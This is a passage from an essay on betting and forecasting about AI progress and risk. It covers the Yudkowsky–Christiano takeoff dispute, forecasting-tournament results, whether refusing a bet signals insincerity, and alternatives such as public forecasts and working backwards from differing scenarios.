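Now suppose Ann thinks the result has a 50% chance of occurring and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. If it occurs, their estimates of the disputed claim would move to 30% and 5.5%, a gap of 24.5 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 10% and 0.5%, a gap of 9.5 points. If the true chance of the result is 30%, halfway between their estimates, the average gap is 14 points. They can expect to agree more afterwards because they disagreed about how likely the result was, and they would have needed that same disagreement to bet on it.

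#### What happened when answers arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored part of an earlier tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the olympiad gold arriving when it did, and experts gave 8.6%. That result favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1, a larger gain than Yudkowsky's over Christiano.

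But over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to trust the worried forecasters more than the unworried ones, or vice versa. They also don't show whether any forecaster became more or less worried after seeing the answers.

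In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the scale they used, credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

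The gap between the two averages fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. This is some evidence that events can bring forecasters closer together without a bet. But the question was about AI's importance, not its danger, and we can't tell from the survey which events were responsible.

On some questions about harm, experts and superforecasters now agree too closely to make a good bet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurred, had an even chance of happening by 2035.

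Scientists in other fields who design a test with their opponents also change their minds only sometimes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had done this, about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed and 24% said nobody's had. Another 41% gave more complicated answers, often saying that each theory held under different conditions.

### Do people believe what they say?

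Refusing to bet is weak evidence that someone who predicts imminent AGI or doom doesn't really believe it. Some who refuse probably don't believe it, and Caplan, Grilo and others have suggested that this is why many refuse.

Suppose 20% of sincere believers would accept a certain offer, along with 5% of people who only talk as if they believed. An acceptance then favours sincerity by 4 to 1. A refusal favours insincerity by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, because most sincere people also refuse, for ordinary reasons such as poor odds or access to a cheaper loan.

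Continuing to refuse a bet after others have fixed every objection is better evidence of insincerity than an initial refusal. So is making other choices that don't fit the forecast. Soares and Kokotajlo look sincere by that standard, since one stopped saving for retirement and the other put off repaying debt.

Accepting a bet isn't perfect evidence of belief either. Colbourn wanted publicity, and Brundage had promised his money to charity whether he won or lost. Ellen treated his bet as a hedge. If the market crashed, he planned to give his winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist the weakened AI companies. Money would be especially useful to him after a crash, so he had a reason to bet on one even if he thought it fairly unlikely.

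Christiano was frustrated by Yudkowsky's repeated remarks that people like Christiano get surprised by reality, though he didn't accuse Yudkowsky of lying. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who calls a way of reasoning "garbage empirically" ought to be willing to bet on something.

Christiano's demand for a bet led Yudkowsky to soften his claim, although they didn't agree on a bet. Yudkowsky said that when he tried to reason in Christiano's way, it seemed to explain the past badly, and he didn't understand why it predicted one thing and not another.

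### What people have tried instead

Making many small bets reduces the influence of luck, especially when the bets are about different things. The four written exams were a weak part of Barnett and Besiroglu's list because they were too similar. But adding bets can't create a disagreement where there isn't one. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A long list of such questions may mostly test whether trends continue, and both sides of the takeoff dispute expected most trends to continue.

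A person can also publish forecasts without waiting for an opponent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly revises its estimates in public. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. One milestone the group forecasts is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An outsider would have trouble checking whether a company has that preference.

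Benchmark scores are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close on four of the five benchmarks it discussed and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. But accurate forecasts don't favour one theory of takeoff unless its opponents expected different scores.

Yudkowsky suggested two ways to handle the lack of an opponent. He offered to give Christiano credit for beating superforecasters, even on questions where Yudkowsky had no forecast. He also considered investing his $6,000 retirement account as Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman recommended, so that he would notice if their way of thinking worked. The superforecaster comparison is better because it provides a second probability for every question, while a few shares can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

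Writing down beforehand how a result would change your mind is the best defence against drift in how you interpret it. Christiano did this in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Because he gave numbers, others could see that he planned to change his view of takeoff more after an AI won a gold medal than his own reasoning seemed to justify. Writing this down takes almost no effort, though nobody can make a person follow through.

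It helps if bettors say what they would conclude from either outcome. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a reader asked the bettor what he would conclude if AI didn't come close. He answered that he would think search algorithms were harder to apply to mathematics than to games such as Go, and that superintelligence was further away. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so that answer never applied.

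Yudkowsky thought it was too ambitious to go straight to betting, because he and Christiano hadn't yet found where they disagreed. They did have clearly different pictures of the last days before AI took over. He proposed working backwards from those pictures and asking whether each possible event would feel more like living in his world or Christiano's.

Christiano responded with some signs that would point towards Yudkowsky's world:

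- AI could run factories that build other factories, but companies weren't using it for this or it was having little economic effect.
- AI could fully replace human programmers, but total investment in improving it was still small.
- DeepMind demonstrated a system that created, say, ten times as much value as the company had spent on research.

The sign about programmers is already weak evidence for Christiano's view, because investment has risen sharply while AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories.

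Working backwards handles the most common obstacle better than the other remedies because it starts where the forecasts differ and looks for the earliest event on which they still differ. But saying that an event "feels like" one world doesn't give odds for it, and the two men never assigned probabilities to these signs. The method led to the proposed bet on machine translation, but Yudkowsky didn't think they had found enough signs for people to know, many years before the end, which world they were in.
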